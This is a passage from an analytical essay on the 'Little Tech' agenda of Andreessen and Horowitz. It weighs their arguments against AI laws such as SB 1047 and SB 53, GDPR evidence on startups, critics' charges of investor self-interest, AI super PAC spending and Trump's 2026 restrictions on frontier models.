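In reply to the wider objection, Wiener said that the shutdown duty ended once a model left its developer's control. The campaign for the bill added, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that developers could release any model openly after testing it and reaching a reasonable judgment about its risks. This refutes the claim that SB 1047 banned open source, but it does not fully answer the worry about liability, because the original developer still had to take reasonable care over modified copies. SB 53 has no such duty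 of care. It mostly requires companies to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and neither requirement gives Meta much reason to withhold a model. The objection was serious in 2024, but it has little force against SB 53, the law California enacted.

### Different rules in every state

A company that sells software online has customers in many states almost from its first day. If each state defines AI differently and wants its own reports, the company has to study every law. At $100,000 per law, ten laws cost $1 million, which again is 20% of a $5 million budget. A large company already has lawyers for this. In its letter, a16z also made the constitutional argument that SB 1047 would burden interstate commerce more than it would benefit California.

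The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. But the laws on frontier models add little to the burden on most startups, since they exempt them from their main duties. New York also amended its act to match California's, and the sponsors of such laws in California, New York and Illinois now work together, according to a California State Senate press release.

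Laws on the use of AI can reach thousands of businesses, including small ones. Colorado's 2024 law on hiring, lending and similar decisions, as passed, applied to developers of any size and gave only partial relief to companies with fewer than 50 employees that used AI. This is awkward for a16z, which wants lawmakers to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. That approach would relieve a handful of very large developers and leave startups with more of the legal work.

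The patchwork argument also supports one national rule, but that rule need not be light. A federal law as strict as California's would end the patchwork just as well as one that did almost nothing. Pre-empting state laws without setting a federal standard would end it too, but would remove the protections in those laws.

### What happened under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, replaced a patchwork of national laws on personal data with a single rule across the EU. Three groups of economists have measured its effects on smaller companies.

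Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The comparison covers only the first months under GDPR, when some investors may have been waiting. If others moved their money to America, the gap would also overstate the worldwide loss, though not Europe's.

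Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many apps have hardly any users, so the departures may have done less harm than it seems. The drop in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which app will succeed. Using a model of the market, they estimated that GDPR would reduce app use, and the benefit to consumers, by about a third in the long run, not counting any gains in privacy.

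In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising.

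These results are the best evidence for Andreessen's argument, and they are a good reason not to require a licence for every AI developer or impose a long list of duties on every business that uses AI. They are much less relevant to SB 53, because the GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, including very small ones, while SB 53's main duties fall on a few companies with very high revenue.

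Even a law that exempts startups could push customers toward large companies. Websites that had to answer for what their suppliers did with personal data apparently felt safer with well-known names. A hospital that must answer for its AI tools might likewise choose Microsoft over a startup it has never heard of. This danger is again greater with rules on use than with rules on frontier developers.

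### Who belongs to Little Tech?

Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young startups, was using the term "Little Tech" before Andreessen and Horowitz published their agenda. In June 2024 it presented its letter against SB 1047 as the voice of Little Tech, as the Politico newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported. Y Combinator agreed with a16z on that bill but differs from it on Big Tech. It supports antitrust action, and in May 2025 it filed a brief in the government's search case against Google, arguing that Google's monopoly had discouraged investment in startups that might challenge it.

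Andreessen and Horowitz complain that regulators stop large companies from buying startups. Such a sale may free up money for new companies, but it also removes a possible competitor and makes the buyer stronger. Little Tech includes both founders who hope to sell to Google and founders who hope to replace it, and they need different policies.

In November 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz issued a joint statement on AI policy with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. They wanted regulation only where its benefits exceed its costs, a focus on misuse, copyright rules that let AI learn from published material, and more government purchasing from startups. Large and small companies can share these aims. But Microsoft is clearly an incumbent, and here it asked for fewer rules rather than for regulation that would protect it from startups.

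OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify as startups or incumbents. Both are young, founded in 2015 and 2021, but by the autumn of 2025 investors valued them at about $500 billion and $183 billion. They are also not fully independent of Big Tech, since Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. Andreessen and Horowitz never say when a successful startup becomes an incumbent. SB 53 sets a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, which both companies far exceed and which is far beyond the founders in garages whom the agenda celebrates.

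## Are the texts investor advocacy or a defence of startups?

Andreessen and Horowitz speak for startups and make their money by investing in them. A startup and its investors usually want the same thing, so it is hard to tell whose interests the two men are defending, although several critics think it is obviously the investors'.

### The critics' case

Six days after the Little Tech Agenda appeared, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, dismissed it as "just a VC wish list". He thinks one rule explains all of it: a16z supports whatever raises the value of the things it owns. In his account, a16z wants crypto to regulate itself and government to leave AI alone because it owns crypto companies and AI startups. It also wants government to buy from those startups, Big Tech to be free to acquire them, and the gains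 to go untaxed.

Karpf's rule fits the agenda better than a libertarian reading, which can't explain the requests for federal help. But a16z has stakes in so many kinds of company that the rule would fit almost any pro-business policy. Karpf also goes too far when he says the two men are fighting a regulator that prevents "outright fraud". They complain about how agencies treat crypto, but they don't ask anyone to legalise fraud.

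In his closing note on Andreessen's first essay, Jacobs complains of a double standard. He points out that Andreessen attacks the motives of AI's critics without examining his own, although he will become dramatically richer if AI succeeds. Jacobs also followed one of the links that Andreessen gives as examples of people paid to attack AI, and it led to a Stanford project that had found many benefits as well as some causes for concern. Andreessen does not hide his interest, since he ends the essay by saying that his firm is "thrilled to back" AI engineers, but he never asks whether it affects his judgement.

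Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, makes a different charge in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (June 2026). He argues that Andreessen and Horowitz cared less about policy than about access to power. He quotes a July 2024 podcast in which they complain that President Biden and his chief financial regulator would not meet them, and then fondly describe a three-hour dinner with Donald Trump. In the same podcast they list several senior Biden officials who did meet them. Masnick also quotes the investor Jason Calacanis as saying that Silicon Valley turned on Biden because he "didn't return their calls". Calacanis was talking about his peers in general, so his remark is weak evidence about Andreessen and Horowitz, and their reaction when Trump began to restrict AI models is a better test.

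### What a16z owns

The firm was already backing AI startups when Andreessen wrote his first essay, and its stakes have grown since. Cooley's *a16z Raises $1.1 Billion For The Machine Age Fund* (2026), an announcement by a law firm that advises a16z, lists more than $15 billion raised in January 2026, $2.2 billion for crypto in May and $1.1 billion in August, a total of over $18 billion in eight months. The customary 2% annual fee on that total would be about $366 million. The May fund brought investors' total commitments to a16z's five crypto funds to $9.8 billion, according to Unchained, a crypto news outlet.

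Some of the companies tied to Andreessen and his firm, a16z, are very large. OpenAI (2026) named a16z among the firms that led its March funding round, which raised $122 billion at an $852 billion valuation. Andreessen has also sat on Meta's board since June 2008, and as a director he owes a duty to its shareholders.

Some of these interests conflict. A part-owner of OpenAI might profit from a licensing system that kept competitors out, which Andreessen opposes. Startups that build on free models want Meta to keep releasing them, while OpenAI would rather sell access to its own. But a duty to test and report would cost both OpenAI and Meta money. The portfolio therefore explains a general dislike of AI rules better than it explains each position.

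### The authors' defence

In their defence, Andreessen and Horowitz can point to their promise to ignore political party. They also say they had to step in because startups "do not show up" in Washington as big companies do.

a16z has a sound economic reason to lobby for startups. A startup with a $5 million budget can't afford a lobbyist, and even if it could, thousands of other startups would benefit without paying. An investor with stakes in hundreds of startups has a reason to pay for lobbying that helps them all. By this reasoning, the profit motive that critics complain about makes a16z a willing advocate, but it will be a reliable one only where startups and their investors agree.

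Andreessen's broader defence is the Manifesto's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. The estimate comes from Nordhaus's study of the American economy between 1948 and 2001. He put the share at 2.2% for businesses outside farming, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Who Gains from Innovation?*. Innovators capture about 7% at first, but their advantage wears away. Most of the remaining value goes to consumers, largely through lower prices.

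Suppose that AI creates $10 trillion of value and innovators keep 2%, or $200 billion, leaving $9.8 trillion for everyone else. If a16z's funds owned 5% of the innovators' share, they would hold $10 billion. The managers customarily keep 20% of the profit, which could be up to $2 billion, depending on what the stakes had cost. Andreessen can be right that the public gains far more than he does and still have an enormous financial reason to say so.

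He can even use the estimate to answer the charge of greed. If a rule blocks useful innovation, the public loses $49 for every dollar that innovators lose, so investors who lobby against it also benefit the public. But 2.2% is an average for a whole economy, and individual companies can keep much more. Nordhaus calculated that the rise in the value of "new economy" companies between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if they could keep 90% of the gains. If OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is 2% of the value it will create, the total is $42.6 trillion. Its investors must expect either a benefit of that size or a much larger share than 2%.

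The estimate also leaves out harm to outsiders. If a safety test cost developers $1 billion in profits and prevented $10 billion of damage to outsiders, society should want the test, but investors would oppose it unless the developers would otherwise have had to pay for the damage. The argument over AI rules is mostly about which ones are like this test, and Nordhaus's figure can't be used to identify them.

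### Andreessen's own standard

In the June 2023 essay, Andreessen says that AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and that readers should treat their statements accordingly. He also says that attacking people's motives isn't enough, and that we should consider even the bootleggers' arguments on their merits.

Andreessen's financial interest is a reason to distrust his word on matters that outsiders can't easily check, such as what startups spend or whether founders would leave California. The a16z letter on SB 1047 shows why, because its evidence on training costs is weak. But his interest is no reason to reject an argument that anyone can examine. Compliance costs do weigh more on small companies, and the claim that AI can't have goals is weak, regardless of his investments.

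### Where investors and startups want different things

The interests of investors and startups differ most clearly over the tax on unrealized gains. Under the Biden administration's $100 million threshold, most founders and nearly all startup employees would have owed nothing. Andreessen would have been liable. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) cited a Forbes estimate that put his wealth at about $1.8 billion. The proposal also let people who held mostly hard-to-sell assets put off much of the tax. It might have made some rich people less willing to back startups, but it did not apply to the pension funds and endowments that supply much of the money. The agenda's claim that the tax would "absolutely kill" startups is hard to believe, and on this issue Andreessen and Horowitz seem to speak mainly for investors.

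Startups themselves are divided on acquisitions. Karpf sees only the investors' side, but founders often want to sell too. However, Y Combinator supports antitrust action against Google, while Andreessen and Horowitz criticize incumbents at length without asking the government to break one up. Andreessen is a director of Meta, which grew by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, so his silence on breakups at least suits his interests.

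The agenda's first complaint is about the regulation of crypto. In the podcast that Masnick quotes, Andreessen and Horowitz call themselves the largest crypto investors in the world. The complaint is not a pretext, because crypto companies are startups too and regulators were suing several of them. But most of a16z's early political money went to crypto rather than to causes that would help startups in every industry, such as easier immigration for engineers.

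Andreessen's first essay already called for government and business to work together to make Western AI dominant, so the change on government help between 2023 and 2024 is smaller than it looks. A fair chance to bid for defence contracts is not a subsidy, but a "whole-of-government program" to help companies sell abroad is harder to reconcile with leaving them to compete. Such a program would also benefit large exporters at least as much as startups.

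### Fairshake and the Trump endorsement

In December 2023 Horowitz announced that a16z would give money to "techno-optimist" candidates. By July 2024, Karpf writes, the firm had put nearly $50 million into political committees. Most of it went to Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which may spend without limit if it does not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman in a House primary in New York. It also helped to unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and crypto sceptic (Fortune, 2025). All three were Democrats, but Porter and Bowman lost to other Democrats, which fits the promise to ignore party.

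*Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), which came out on 16 July 2024, eleven days after the agenda, compared the two candidates' policies on startups, crypto, AI and tax, and endorsed Trump. Horowitz and Andreessen had discussed Trump's platform with him over dinner, including a pledge to repeal Biden's AI order. Horowitz liked the simplicity of Trump's view that AI is very scary but America has to beat China. "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them," Horowitz said, and he compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour.

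Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) reports that Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. This gave Andreessen and Horowitz what they had asked for, although the order had restricted AI companies much less than they implied.

### Attempts to pre-empt the states

State laws were the next target. An early version of Trump's 2025 budget bill would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, as Stahura (2025) noted in an investors' newsletter. Supporters then tried to add a ban to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out again, according to Briefly's *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks*.

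In December 2025 Trump tried to block state AI laws without Congress by signing an order that told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force and sue states over those laws. The Contrarian's *The Great AI Sellout*, an opinion piece, argues that he has no authority to block them. The legal point is sound, since a president cannot cancel a state law by order. The task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. A state may still hesitate to pass a law if it expects to be sued.

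*Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*, a post on the investor Joe Lonsdale's blog, defends pre-emption. Under its proposal, states could still punish harmful outcomes, such as the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material, and federal law would displace only "50 different systems regulating the math behind AI". This is close to a16z's position that governments should regulate how AI is used instead of how it is developed. Unless Congress also set a standard, nobody would regulate development.

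### Leading the Future

Whatever was true in 2024, Little Tech now shows up in politics. In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched an AI super PAC called Leading the Future. They modelled it on Fairshake and chose as one of its leaders Fairshake's spokesman, who had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported in April that a16z's two founders had given it $25 million. By June it had raised more than $125 million. Common Dreams, citing the *New York Times*, reported that a16z and its founders had spent $115 million on the 2026 elections, more than Elon Musk or George Soros.

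The PAC's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, whose main duties fall on a few very large developers. A group that existed to protect small startups would have had little reason to target him first. OpenAI, whose president helped fund the PAC, had a more obvious reason to oppose him.

John O'Farrell, the first general partner that a16z hired, condemned the campaign in *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (*New York Times*, 2026). He wrote that the PAC had run $6 million of advertisements against Bores that hardly mentioned AI, including one that attacked him over software for the immigration authorities. O'Farrell thinks the aim was to frighten other legislators away from AI regulation. He concedes that bad rules could seriously hold back the technology. He also objects to Public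 First Action, which is backed by Anthropic executives and others and spent more than $3 million to support Bores. His criticism is credible because he knows the firm and shares its optimism about technology, though he can only infer what the PAC's donors intended.

The attacks may have helped Bores at first. On the eve of the primary, Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued that he had gained support after they began and that the crypto industry's campaign strategy doesn't work for AI. A likely reason is that few voters cared about crypto, while many worry about AI and notice when its investors attack a candidate. But Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who rebuffed both camps (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted but did not gain an ally, and one race with several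 candidates can't show how much the money mattered.

### Trump's restrictions of June 2026

In the same month, Trump, whom Andreessen and Horowitz had endorsed, began to decide which AI models Americans could use. He signed an order creating a nominally voluntary testing programme for frontier models. On 12 June the government told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Coinlive, a crypto news site, reported that this included those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. Two weeks later the government restored access for about a hundred named companies and agencies, and it eventually allowed a wider release after Anthropic strengthened its filters against misuse. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

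Dean Ball, who had helped to write Trump's original AI policy, called the result a de facto licensing system. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence, so every request would be refused. Trump's restrictions came much closer than Biden's order to creating the small group of government-approved companies that Andreessen had warned of in 2023. Startups lost access to models they might have built on unless they were among the hundred on the list.

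Andreessen wrote about AI regulation on X that month. Coinlive describes a long satirical post in which he mocked both sides. He joked that today's regulators would have banned horse-drawn carriages, then ironically praised the vast compliance industry that regulation would create. Coinlive says he reached no single conclusion. Masnick looked for signs that Andreessen or Horowitz regretted backing Trump and found none.

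Their silence about the restrictions is hard to reconcile with the view that they defend startups. It doesn't fit Karpf's theory well either, because the restrictions hurt OpenAI, which a16z partly owns. Masnick's explanation, that they value their access to Trump too much to criticise him, fits better. But they may have objected in private, or decided that the danger was now real. Horowitz had said in 2024 that he would accept regulation once something happened to justify it.

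The dispute over formal rules continued into August, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long defence of his company's support for regulation. The investor Gavin Baker had accused Anthropic of wanting a world in which only it and the government decided who could use the most powerful AI. David Sacks, who had left the White House by then, said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences (Fortune, 2026). Ball could not find published requirements in Trump's system like those for a driving test. Trump's orders are also no more permanent than Biden's was, since any later president can revoke them in a day. Only Congress can write longer-lasting rules or pre-empt state laws by statute, and it twice declined to pre-empt them in 2025.
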